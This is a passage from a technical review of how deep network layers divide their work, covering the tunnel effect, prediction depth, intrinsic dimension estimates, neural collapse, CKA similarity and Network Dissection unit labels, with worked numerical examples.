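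The measure may be at fault. Sciandra and colleagues interpret a rising ratio as a sign that the layer's space is becoming richer, with individual images moving further apart, although read literally it means that the classes overlap more. The images need not move apart at the layer where a linear probe's accuracy levels off. The border also shifts by about one layer when Sciandra and colleagues repeat training from a different random start.

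### What the tunnel does

The tunnel adds little accuracy, but it changes the representation considerably. Masarczyk and colleagues estimated each layer's numerical rank, which is the number of independent directions of variation at least a thousandth as strong as the strongest. In the MLPs and VGG-19, the rank falls through the tunnel to roughly the number of classes. Representations of images in the same class move closer together and the class averages move apart, which resembles a phenomenon called neural collapse. In VGG-19, the rank of the deeper layers fell within the first 75 training steps. ResNet-34 keeps a higher rank, which rises suddenly at layer 29.

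Compression can remove distinctions that the network's own task doesn't need but another task might. To test this, Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. Probe accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and fell from there on. Accuracy fell least on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. They also trained networks on CIFAR-100 and tested them on CIFAR-10. Networks that had learned more classes had shorter tunnels, and their accuracy began to fall at a later layer.

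An experiment with two successive tasks shows how large this loss of accuracy can be. VGG-19 first learned five classes of CIFAR-10 and then the other five, after which it had largely forgotten the first five. Masarczyk and colleagues then trained a new output layer on the original five classes. It reached 74.4 per cent accuracy when attached to the end of the extractor, but 56.1 per cent when attached to the end of the tunnel. The tunnel in this test came from the network's training on those same five classes, so the lower accuracy was not simply due to a tunnel trained for the wrong task.

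The tunnels from the two tasks were interchangeable only when both tasks had the same number of classes. In that case, combining the extractor from one task with the tunnel from the other changed accuracy by at most slightly more than one percentage point. A tunnel trained on fewer classes did badly on the task with more. So the tunnel appears to adapt to the number of classes, but hardly at all to which classes they are.

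The tunnel's training affects performance, even though its weights change much less during training than the extractor's do. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their random starting values, performance deteriorated significantly (they don't give a figure). This is consistent with the probe results. A probe measures what a newly trained classifier can do with the extractor's output, but the network's own output layer has learned to use the trained tunnel's output. Resetting the tunnel changes that input without retraining the output layer.

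Removing the tunnel and training a new output layer is a fairer test of whether the tunnel is needed. Masarczyk and colleagues trained shorter VGG networks from scratch on the two five-class tasks. These networks were about as accurate as the full network unless they had fewer layers than its extractor.

Sciandra and colleagues remove the tail during training. Once every layer has kept the same label, extractor or tail, for 15 passes through the data, they cut the network at the border, attach one linear layer and continue training. This removed between 35 and 94 per cent of the weights, depending on the network and dataset. Across 21 combinations, the shortened networks ranked slightly better for accuracy on average than the full ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. On Fashion-MNIST, the shortened ResNet-18 reached 93.57 per cent and the full one 93.85.

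The VGG networks had the largest savings, partly because they have two fully connected layers of 4,096 units near the output. The connections between these two layers alone contain almost 17 million weights. However, the depth of the cut matters more than the number of weights left. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-10 cut after layer 5 reached about 61 per cent accuracy, while one cut after layer 2 reached only 24 per cent, despite having more weights in total. A better-designed output layer raised the second network's accuracy, but only to 45 per cent.

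For these image tasks, a network can learn equally well without tunnel layers. This doesn't mean that one can remove them from a trained network without changing anything else.

### Prediction depth

Average accuracy can hide differences between images. Even if a probe at layer 7 has reached 95 per cent of the final accuracy, the answer for a minority of difficult images may still depend on later layers. Baldock and colleagues introduced prediction depth, which identifies the layer at which the answer can be read for each image separately.

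An image's prediction depth is measured by taking a nearest-neighbour vote at the input and after each layer or block. It is the earliest point from which every vote agrees with the network's final answer. The depth is 0 if all the votes agree with that answer, including the one on the raw pixels.

Suppose a network has six layers and classifies three photographs:

| Vote at | Photograph of a ship | Photograph of a cat | Photograph of a bird |
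|---|---|---|---|
| Input | ship | frog | bird |
| Layer 1 | ship | cat | bird |
| Layer 2 | ship | cat | bird |
| Layer 3 | ship | dog | bird |
| Layer 4 | ship | cat | aeroplane |
| Layer 5 | ship | cat | aeroplane |
| Layer 6 | ship | cat | aeroplane |
| Network's answer | ship | cat | aeroplane |
| Prediction depth | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The vote for the second photograph is "cat" at layers 1 and 2 but not at layer 3, so its prediction depth is 4. The bird also has a prediction depth of 4, although the correct answer could be read from the start and the network's final answer was wrong. Prediction depth depends on the network's answer, not the true label, so a large value can mean either that the right answer emerged late or that a wrong answer replaced it.

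Baldock and colleagues considered linear probes for this purpose but decided against them because, in VGG-16, a linear classifier can separate the entire CIFAR-10 training set after the first convolution. Almost all training images would then have the same depth. Nearest-neighbour probes do worse until the images have formed clusters, which can happen many layers later.

They trained 250 networks for each combination of four datasets and three architectures (ResNet-18, VGG-16 and an MLP with seven hidden layers), each time holding back a random tenth of the training images. This gives each image one average depth across the networks that trained on it and another across the networks that did not.

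Average prediction depth in ResNet-18 is lowest for Fashion-MNIST, followed by SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The accuracies of the trained networks provide a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the hidden layers:

| Network | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93% | 95% | 83% | 56% |
| VGG-16 | 93% | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| MLP | 90% | 85% | 59% | 29% |

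For the MLP, the two orders are identical. For the convolutional networks, the first two datasets swap places, and the nearest-neighbour probe probably explains why. Most Fashion-MNIST images already have a settled prediction at the input, so garments of the same type must resemble one another pixel by pixel. House numbers vary in colour and background, so two photographs of an 8 can have very different pixels even if a convolutional network easily recognises both.

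Prediction depth thus partly measures how much a network has to rearrange the raw images before those of the same class become neighbours, which is related to difficulty but not the same. Fashion-MNIST has the smallest average prediction depth of the four datasets, but the longest extractor in VGG-16 by the variance ratio of Sciandra and colleagues. The claim that harder datasets use more layers is therefore hard to assess without knowing how layer use is measured.

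### Agreement, accuracy and speed of learning

The results for individual images are more reliable. An image's prediction depth changes little when Baldock and colleagues retrain a network from a different random start, and it correlates across architectures. The correlation is stronger between ResNet-18 and VGG-16, which are both convolutional, than between VGG-16 and the MLP.

Agreement on an image that the networks had not trained on was measured as the number of networks that gave the most common answer. Nearly all networks agreed on images with a low prediction depth. At greater depths agreement could be much lower, and the lowest agreement observed fell roughly linearly with depth. An image's prediction depth in a single network was enough to predict how far 24 others would agree on it.

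Predictions that settled in early layers were also more often correct. But some images have a low prediction depth and almost every network gives them the same wrong label, so agreement between networks does not guarantee accuracy.

Images whose prediction settles in an early layer also tend to be learned early in training. Baldock and colleagues count an image as learned at the training step after which the network's answer no longer changes. The connection is clearest in their experiment with false labels, in which they replaced 40 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random and trained VGG-16 on the result. Early in training, the network tended to assign the relabelled images to their original classes, and it learned the false labels later. Similarly, in the trained network, nearest-neighbour probes placed many relabelled images in their original classes at earlier layers and in the false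 classes only at later layers.

The late layers are storing exceptions here, as they would for an image of an 8 relabelled as a 3. A prediction can therefore settle late even when the problem doesn't require many steps.

How a network is trained also affects prediction depth. Images with a low prediction depth usually have a large gap between the network's highest and second-highest scores. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the correlation between depth and the logarithm of this gap was −0.70. Baldock and colleagues therefore trained VGG-16 to tell horses from deer in a way that produces very small gaps. They used an error function that drops to zero once an answer is correct, and they adjusted the network in tiny steps, each based on all 4,096 training images. The classes then formed clusters only in the last layers, much deeper in the network than after ordinary training on the same images.

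However, this network was also much less accurate, at 69.5 per cent compared with 87.6. Baldock and colleagues acknowledge that many other factors could have contributed. Even so, the same architecture can reach its predictions for the same images at very different depths, so prediction depth can't depend on the image alone.

### Three kinds of hard image

An image can have one prediction depth when the network has trained on it and a very different one when it has not. Baldock and colleagues use this difference to separate easy images from three kinds of difficult ones:

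| | Settles early after training on it | Settles late after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Settles early when unseen | easy | looks like a different class |
| Settles late when unseen | ambiguous unless the label is given | ambiguous |

In CIFAR-10's bird class, small garden birds are easy for ResNet-18, but a bird in flight against a blue sky looks like an aeroplane. If the network has not trained on that image, the image's neighbours quickly and consistently vote for "aeroplane". If the network has trained on it as a bird, the correct vote emerges only in late layers. Mislabelled images show the same pattern.

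Images of ostriches are ambiguous unless the label is given. If a network hasn't trained on a particular ostrich picture, its prediction settles in a late layer and is often wrong, but a network that has trained on the picture can easily connect it to other birds. The fully ambiguous images are unclear photographs or members of rare subgroups, and the network's answer for these can depend on its random initialization. A single difficulty score would merge all three kinds of image, even though the network processes them differently.

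Many images that are ambiguous without their label follow the same pattern as the bird in the invented example: the early votes favour the correct class, and later layers replace it with a wrong one. Baldock and colleagues took the 100 most extreme cases and compared the full network with a nearest-neighbour probe at layer 4 of ResNet-18. The network classified 25 per cent correctly, and the probe 98 per cent.

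The improvement is striking, but it depends on how the images were chosen. Identifying an image that settles early after training requires its true label, so nobody could pick out such images in advance and send only those to the probe. Settling early also means that an image's neighbours in the early layers tend to have its true label. Still, the result shows that an extra layer can make a particular image harder to classify correctly, even when it improves accuracy overall.

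Baldock and colleagues also discuss another definition, which would come closer to the number of layers an image needs. It involves training networks of many depths without the image, then finding how many layers a network needs to classify it correctly. They thought this would take too much computation. It might also rank images differently by difficulty, because earlier research found that one image can be easier than another for a shallow network but harder for a deep one.

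### Tables instead of photographs

Four image datasets are too few to establish that harder tasks settle at later layers. In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared 272 datasets using TabPFN-3, a transformer that classifies the rows of tables. Given some labeled rows and some new ones, it predicts the missing labels without further training, so the same weights can handle every dataset. Gong and colleagues studied the 24 layers that compare rows with one another, numbered 0 to 23.

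The prediction at each layer comes from applying the model's own output step, in which the labelled rows vote with weights that depend on their similarity to the new row. The stabilisation depth is the earliest layer from which the predicted class stays the same as the final one. This measure is very similar to prediction depth, except that the votes come from the model's own output step instead of a separate probe.

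About 72 per cent of the rows had settled on their final class by layer 9. Another 16 per cent left the final class and later returned to it, 11 per cent reached it only in the middle or late layers, and 1 per cent changed class repeatedly.

Gong and colleagues measure how hard a dataset is by the model's final accuracy a, corrected for the accuracy of guessing among C classes:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 1/C) / (1 − 1/C)

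Difficulty is 0 for perfect accuracy and 1 for guessing. With four classes and an accuracy of 85 per cent, it is 1 − 0.60/0.75, or 0.2. On harder datasets, the answer settled at a later layer on average. This result is better evidence than the ranking of four image datasets, because it covers far more tasks and difficulty is not measured from the intermediate layers.

For each row, they also divided the distance to the nearest row of another class by the distance to the nearest row of the same class. A ratio below 1 means that the row's closest neighbour belongs to a different class. Ho counts such rows to measure the difficulty of a whole dataset. The median ratio was 1.52 for rows that settled early and 0.81 for rows that changed class repeatedly.

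Gong and colleagues found that the later layers make the answers more accurate. Stopping at layer 13 reduced accuracy more on datasets that settled late. Between layers 9 and 23, accuracy also rose more for rows in ambiguous surroundings than for well-separated ones, which were mostly correct already. Close cases would tend to settle late even if the later layers did nothing useful, because any small change to the representation can switch the answer when two classes are almost tied, but such random switching would not improve accuracy.

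Rows with ambiguous surroundings gain more overall after layer 9 because many more of them are wrong at that layer, not because the later layers are especially good at correcting them. Ambiguous rows that were wrong at layer 9 were less likely than other wrong rows to be correct at the end, and those that were correct at layer 9 were more likely to become wrong.

Part of the apparent benefit of depth comes from how Gong and colleagues read the layers. They used the output step, which was trained for the last layer and may not suit the earlier ones. On 72 of the datasets, its average accuracy rose from 80.4 per cent at layer 2 to 87.4 per cent at layer 23. When they trained a separate classifier for each layer, accuracy rose from 82.2 to 85.6 per cent, a gain about half as large but still clearly above zero.

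The 95 per cent threshold can also obscure how much the later layers matter. With separate classifiers, layer 2 reaches 96 per cent of the accuracy of layer 23, so nearly all of TabPFN-3 would be tunnel by the criterion that Masarczyk and colleagues applied to image networks. Yet reversing or shuffling its layers lowered accuracy on most of the datasets that Gong and colleagues tested, as did running a single layer repeatedly instead of the full sequence. Like resetting the tunnel, these changes were made to a trained model, so they cannot show whether a shorter model could have learned the same tasks. The representations also keep changing in the later layers. Even for rows whose predicted class stays the same from layer 9 onwards, some of the largest changes occur in the last few layers.

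## Geometry: dimension, clustering and similarity across layers

Probes reveal little about how a representation changes once the answer has settled. Researchers study these changes by treating a set of inputs as a cloud of points in each layer. They measure how many directions the cloud extends in, whether it splits into clusters, and how closely its arrangement matches that of another layer. These measurements don't require anyone to interpret individual units or directions.

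### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

A rolled-up sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space, but two numbers specify any position on it. Its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which it varies locally, is 2. Similarly, a layer with 4,096 activations represents each input as a point in 4,096-dimensional space, but these points may have an intrinsic dimension of only 20.

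Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced an estimator called TwoNN, which needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball of radius r is proportional to r^d. If the points are evenly spread, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball that reaches out to the second. The chance that it lies within a fraction 1/μ of that ball's radius is the ratio of the two volumes, so

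P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ^(−d)

The density of the points has dropped out, and only d is left. For N points, the value of d that makes the observed ratios most likely is

d ≈ N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

Take five points on a straight line, at positions 0, 1, 4, 5 and 12:

| Position | r₁ | r₂ | r₂/r₁ | ln(r₂/r₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.386 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.099 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.099 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.386 |
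| 12 | 7 | 8 | 1.14 | 0.134 |

The logarithms add up to 5.10, so the estimate is 5/5.10 = 0.98, close to the true dimension of 1. The result would be the same if the line ran diagonally through a space of 4,096 dimensions, because the estimate depends only on the distances between points. In practice, though, five points are far too few. Positions 0, 1, 3, 7 and 12, for example, would give 1.66.

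High dimensions are harder to estimate because the ratios get very close to 1. In two dimensions, the second neighbour is typically 41 per cent further away than the first. The gap is 3.5 per cent in 20 dimensions and 0.7 per cent in 100. Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 13.91 from 2,500 points in a 14-dimensional cube. But Schulte and Rügamer show in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) that TwoNN and similar methods underestimate high dimensions, and that the error grows drastically as the true dimension rises.

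The estimate also depends on scale. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. Samples of about 1,000 points gave a dimension of 2. Larger samples gave higher values because neighbours were close enough for the noise to affect the distances between them. Doimo's *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2022) describes a later estimator, Gride, which varies the scale by using more distant neighbours, such as the second and fourth.

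### A rise and a fall

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied TwoNN to 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They estimated the dimension separately for each of the seven largest categories, using 500 images per category. In the VGG networks and ResNets, the average dimension rose to between 100 and 120 at a relative depth of 0.2 to 0.4, then fell towards the output, often to around ten. These networks had between 11 and 152 layers, but the rising parts of their curves largely coincided when plotted against relative depth, as we would expect if deeper networks spread the same process over more layers.

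Networks with a lower-dimensional last hidden layer tended to be more accurate. Ansuini and colleagues estimated this layer's dimension from about 2,000 training images of all categories and compared it with the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses. The dimension was about 25 in AlexNet, the least accurate network, and about 12 in ResNet-152. The correlation between dimension and error was 0.94 across all the networks and 0.99 among the ResNets. However, the networks also differ in depth and design, so the correlation can't establish that a lower dimension causes higher accuracy.

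The profile comes from training. In a VGG-16 with random weights, the dimension barely changed from layer to layer. When Ansuini and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with shuffled labels, the dimension rose in the second half of the network instead of falling. That network memorised its training images perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones.

In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, it took about 200 principal components (the perpendicular straight directions of greatest variation) to cover 90 per cent of the variance, while TwoNN estimated a dimension of about 18. The points therefore appear to lie on a strongly curved surface. The numerical rank that falls through the tunnel also counts straight directions, so it measures a different property from TwoNN.

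### The peak in transformers

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, found a similar early peak in transformers that learn by predicting parts of their own input. In models of protein sequences, the dimension peaked at 20 to 32, higher in larger models, then fell to between 5 and 7 and rose again near the output. In the larger versions of Image GPT, which generates pictures pixel by pixel, the dimension peaked at around 30, fell to 22 and rose to a second, lower peak.

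The layers with low dimension grouped related inputs best. At the minimum dimension between the two peaks in the largest Image GPT, which was trained without labels, 35 per cent of an image's nearest neighbours belonged to the same ImageNet class. A classifier can keep compressing its input until the output, but these models have to recover details of theirs, so Valeriani and colleagues compare them to an encoder followed by a decoder. Their evidence on language models was preliminary. GPT-2-XL lacked Image GPT's second peak in dimension, and Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters had three peaks.

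In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five language models with 32 layers each. They gave the models 20-token passages from three text collections and used Gride to estimate the dimension of the last-token vectors. In four of the models, the main peak in dimension began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. When the word order was shuffled, the dimension stayed low throughout. In Pythia, the only model whose training they followed, the peak grew over time.

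Models whose peak began earlier tended to be better at predicting the next token. The rank correlation between the start of the peak and average surprisal (a measure of prediction error) was 0.65. However, the 15 data points come from only five models, and OPT's late peak may account for much of the correlation.

Cheng and colleagues also found that probes for grammar and meaning came close to their best accuracy within the peak, whereas Valeriani and colleagues placed the most meaningful representations in the valley after it. Both results could be correct, because the methods differ. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens and looked at nearest neighbours, while Cheng and colleagues used the last token and trained classifiers. As in the XOR network, a classifier can separate classes that have not yet formed clusters.

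### Dimension and dataset difficulty

To find out how the difficulty of a task affects dimension, Janik and Witaszczyk (2020), in *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*, trained the same network, ResNet-56, on different datasets. They used a linear measure. If rᵢ is the share of the variance along principal component i, then

effective dimension = exp(−Σ rᵢ ln rᵢ)

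Two components with equal shares give a value of 2. Shares of 90 and 10 per cent give 1.38, because the second component contributes little. Each position in an image was a separate data point, described by the 16, 32 or 64 numbers a layer computes there.

In the last of each network's three main blocks, the effective dimension was low for a coloured version of MNIST and higher for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It also rose when Janik and Witaszczyk cut images into 16 pieces and rearranged them, which made the task harder without changing the classes or the number of images. The measure doesn't use the labels. Every network had the same number of layers and units, so differences in size can't explain the result.

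They also recorded which ReLU units were active for each input. On harder datasets, the units in the last block switched on and off more independently of one another. Units in the block were active about half the time on average on every dataset, so the greater variety in activation patterns came mainly from less coordination between units.

However, difficulty raises the dimension only if the network learns the task. When CIFAR-10's labels were random, the three networks that memorised them had the highest effective dimension of all, and the two that failed had the lowest. These results show that late layers keep more independent directions when the task requires finer distinctions, but not how many layers a dataset needs.

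### What the early rise measures

The early rise in estimated dimension may be a result of how the data are scaled and sampled. If a few hundred points are scattered on a ribbon a thousand times longer than it is wide, each point's nearest neighbours lie along the ribbon's length, and the estimated dimension is close to 1. When a layer shrinks the length enough, some of the nearest neighbours lie across the width instead, and the estimate rises to 2, although the ribbon was two-dimensional from the start.

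Ansuini and colleagues produced this effect deliberately in a small MNIST network that at first showed no early rise. They brightened each image by a random amount, which stretched the data in one direction and reduced the estimated dimension of the input from about 13 to 3. A network trained on these images still classified about 98 per cent correctly, but the dimension of its representations rose in the early layers before falling. Cagnetta and colleagues give the same explanation for early rises in general. They trained convolutional networks on artificial hierarchical data with no such stretched direction, and the dimension fell steadily from layer to layer.

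If this explanation is correct, early layers should lose information about brightness. Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Prune and distill*, found this loss in a trained VGG-16. From the first layer on, its single units carried much less information about the brightness of their part of the image than those in an untrained VGG-16. Information about contrast rose until the third convolutional layer and then dropped below the untrained level. They also found a rise and fall in dimension across four areas of the rat visual cortex, where earlier recordings had shown a similar loss of brightness and contrast information.

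Schulte and Rügamer raise the more fundamental objection that the true dimension can't increase from one layer to the next, so an estimate that rises isn't measuring it. Standard layers are Lipschitz functions, meaning that they can increase the distance between two points by at most some fixed factor. Such a function can bend, fold or flatten a surface, but it can't turn a line into a surface. A language model with a finite vocabulary can receive only finitely many texts of a given length, so the true dimension of its representations of those texts is zero, as it is for any finite set of points.

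They instead examined what changes the estimates, using three language models. In the early layers, the distances to near and more distant neighbours grow by similar amounts. If a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.2, and both distances grow by 1, their ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.1 and the dimension calculated from this point alone rises from 5.5 to 10.5. The estimates also rose and fell with an entropy measure of how evenly the variance is spread across directions. This measure is closely related to the effective dimension of Janik and Witaszczyk.

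Schulte and Rügamer suggest reading the curves as changes in this spread. That may be too simple, since Ansuini and colleagues found that the number of principal components followed a similar profile in trained and untrained networks, while the profile of the TwoNN estimate differed. The geometry does differ between trained and untrained models, and between normal and shuffled text, but a peak in the curve is not evidence that the network has added degrees of freedom.

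### How classes form clusters

TwoNN can't measure how tight a cluster is. If every class shrinks to a thousandth of its size around its own centre, the ratios of distances within each class, which TwoNN relies on, stay the same. Measuring how far classes have separated requires comparing the variation within classes with the variation between them.

In the last hidden layer, this process can end in neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020 in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*. It develops when training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly. The images of each class converge towards their average. The class averages move to equal distances from one another, as far apart as possible, and the weights of the output layer line up with them. The network comes to assign each image to the class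 whose average is nearest. With ten classes, the directions from the overall centre to any two class averages end up about 96 degrees apart.

He and Su found a regularity in the layers before this, which they published in 2023 in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*. They measure how poorly the classes are separated with

D = trace(S_w S_b⁺)

where S_w describes the variation within classes, S_b describes the variation between class averages, and S_b⁺ is the inverse of S_b (or its nearest equivalent if no exact inverse exists). In a single dimension, D is the ratio that Sciandra and colleagues used to locate the end of the extractor. In trained networks of several designs, D falls by a roughly constant factor ρ per layer:

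D after layer l ≈ ρ^l · D at the input

Suppose D is 64 at the input and ρ is 0.5. D is then 32 after one layer, 1 after six and 0.25 after eight. A 16-layer network with the same initial and final D would have a ρ of 0.71, so each layer would make a proportionally smaller improvement.

Equal progress in every layer is compatible with the division into extractor and tunnel. Once the classes no longer overlap, tightening them further can't raise a probe's accuracy, so a drop in D from 0.5 to 0.25 may not have the effect that a drop from 64 to 32 does. A network could therefore follow the law exactly while its accuracy levelled off halfway through. The law fits the view that layers refine one answer in small steps, but D is a single number per layer, and layers that do very different things could reduce it by the same factor.

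Clusters can also appear suddenly. Doimo looked for densely packed regions in ResNet-152's representations of ImageNet images. At layer 34, the images formed a single cloud. By layer 97, they had split into two clusters, animals and objects, and clusters for individual classes appeared only around layer 140. This is compatible with a steady decline in D, because a cluster becomes visible only when the gaps around it are large compared with its width. In a Vision Transformer, a transformer that classifies images, clusters appeared more gradually and as early as the middle of the network.

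The order runs from broad categories to narrow ones. This hierarchy differs from the sequence of edges, parts and whole objects that people usually expect of image networks.

Complete collapse is mainly a property of the last layers. *Feature Learning in Deep Classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, by Rangamani and colleagues, reports that within-class variation shrinks relative to between-class variation with depth, and that between-class variation dominates only in the top layers. In *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks*, Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul looked for the earliest layer at which the examples in every class are closest to their own class average. The more labels they randomised, the later this layer came. This agrees with the late predictions that Baldock and colleagues found for relabelled images. Networks can collapse even on random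 labels, so collapse in the last layer does not prove that a network has learned something general.

The full pattern is also impossible when a layer has too few dimensions for the number of classes. A layer with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,097 class averages at equal distances from one another, and most language models have many more classes than that, one for each token in the vocabulary.

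### Comparing layers with CKA

The usual way to compare two layers is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019 in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let X and Y be tables of the activations of two layers, with one row per input and one column per unit, and subtract each column's average. In its linear form,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

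where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The layers can have different numbers of units. The formula amounts to listing how similar every pair of inputs is in each layer and then comparing the two lists. A score of 1 means that the lists are proportional.

Rotating the activation space or scaling all directions equally doesn't change the CKA score. This is useful because two networks can hold the same information in different directions, but it also means that CKA can't show whether individual units respond to the same things. Stretching one direction more than the others does change the score, and high-variance directions affect it far more than low-variance ones.

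For example, suppose two layers have two units each. One unit behaves identically in both layers, while the other units are unrelated to it and to each other. If all units have the same standard deviation, CKA is 0.5. If the shared unit's standard deviation is ten times that of the others, CKA rises to 0.9999, even though the layers still differ in one of their two units.

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith used CKA to compare ResNets of many sizes. In networks of moderate size, layers at equal relative depth were the most similar, even when one network was much deeper than the other. As with the curves of Ansuini and colleagues, the deeper network seems to spread a similar process over more layers. Networks that were very wide or deep for the amount of training data instead contained a long run of neighbouring layers that were all highly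 similar, which Nguyen and colleagues called block structure. Smaller networks also developed it when trained on less data.

The layers in the block may be surplus, since probes gained little accuracy inside it and removing some of its layers did little harm. But all layers of a block shared one dominant principal component, so their high CKA scores could have the same cause as the 0.9999 in the example. The blocks of two networks trained from different random starts were also dissimilar, which would be odd if the blocks simply passed on a finished answer.

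In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), the same three researchers traced the block to a small group of images that share a simple property, such as background colour. These images produce very large activations in the block's layers and dominate the comparison. The images responsible can change with the random initialisation. High CKA inside a block therefore shows that the layers represent a few unusual images similarly, but it doesn't show how much they change the representation of all the others.

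CKA can also be misleading for networks that behave alike. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari and colleagues show that moving a group of points away from the rest can change the score considerably, even if a flat boundary still separates the classes. They also altered networks so that their CKA scores changed substantially while their outputs stayed nearly the same. CKA scores are therefore weak evidence about whether two layers do different work or one of them is surplus.

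Measures based on neighbours are less sensitive to a few extreme points. In the protein models, Valeriani and colleagues measured the share of a point's nearest neighbours that stay the same from one layer to the next. This share was only about half during the peak in dimension, but over 90 per cent on the plateau that followed in the larger models, so the plateau layers made much smaller changes.

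Cheng and colleagues used a measure called information imbalance. They took each input's nearest neighbour in layer A, looked up its rank among the input's neighbours in layer B, averaged these ranks and multiplied the result by 2/N, where N is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs and an average rank of 50, the imbalance is 0.1. The value is near 0 when A predicts the neighbours in B and near 1 when it doesn't. Unlike CKA, the measure can have different values from A to B and from B to A, which shows whether one layer contains information that the other lacks.

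By this measure, the layers at the peak of one language model predicted those at the peak of another, but they predicted relatively few of the later layers in their own model. CKA gave broadly similar results, so in this case the finding doesn't depend on CKA's particular weaknesses.

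## What people can recognise in single units and features at each depth

The oldest expectation about depth, that edge detectors come before units for whole objects, is largely a claim about single units. Testing it requires a way to identify what a unit responds to. Linear probes and CKA don't show whether a single unit represents something a person could name.

### Giving a unit a meaning

In a convolutional network, researchers usually count one grid of weights and the map it produces as a single unit. The simplest way to label a unit is to run many images through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. If the top nine all show dogs, the unit may be responding to dogs, to fur, or to the grass behind the dogs.

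Feature visualisation creates an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. A program starts from a random image, works out how each pixel affects the unit's activation, changes the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeats this many times. The network's weights stay fixed. Without further constraints, this tends to produce noisy patterns that people can't interpret, so researchers shift and rotate the image between steps, which favours patterns that still activate the unit after small movements.

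Both methods leave it to a person to find the name. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this step with a collection of images in which people or programs had already labelled 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. The concepts are colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each unit, the method works as follows:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
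2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in the collection.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, compare the marked pixels M with the pixels L that carry the concept's label, across all images together, using the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it is above 0.04.

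If a unit's marked regions cover 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500, and 500 pixels belong to both, the union is 2,000 pixels and the IoU is 0.25. Only very good detectors score that high. The threshold of 0.04 is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass it if about 8 per cent of each region's pixels overlap with the other. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that its units match, so ten units that match "dog" add only one to the score.

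### Counts by layer

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, compared these labels with human descriptions of the units in AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers and in this case had learned to recognise scenes. People wrote a short phrase for each unit after looking at the image patches that excited it most, and others judged whether the phrase was valid. The table counts the units with a valid description:

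| Type of description | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| All, out of the layer's units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

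Colours and textures make up 96 per cent of the describable units in layer 1 and 18 per cent in layer 5, where most of the rest are objects. This fits the expected order at both ends, but the middle step is missing, because units for parts never outnumber units for objects. Layer 2 already has 22 object units but no part units. VGG-16 comes slightly closer to the expected order. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar procedure to a version trained on scenes and found that units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 objects and 22 parts, while units two layers earlier matched 28 objects and 25 parts.

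The automatic labels were less reliable in early layers. Raters accepted 37 per cent of them in AlexNet's layer 1 and 71 per cent in layer 5. This is partly because the vocabulary contains 584 objects but only 47 textures and 11 colours, and has no category for edges. Common colours are also hard to match at the IoU threshold of 0.04. If a colour covers more than an eighth of all pixels, a unit that marks only 0.5 per cent of all pixels cannot reach the threshold, even if it responds only to that colour. Some of the rise in matched concepts with depth may therefore come from the method.

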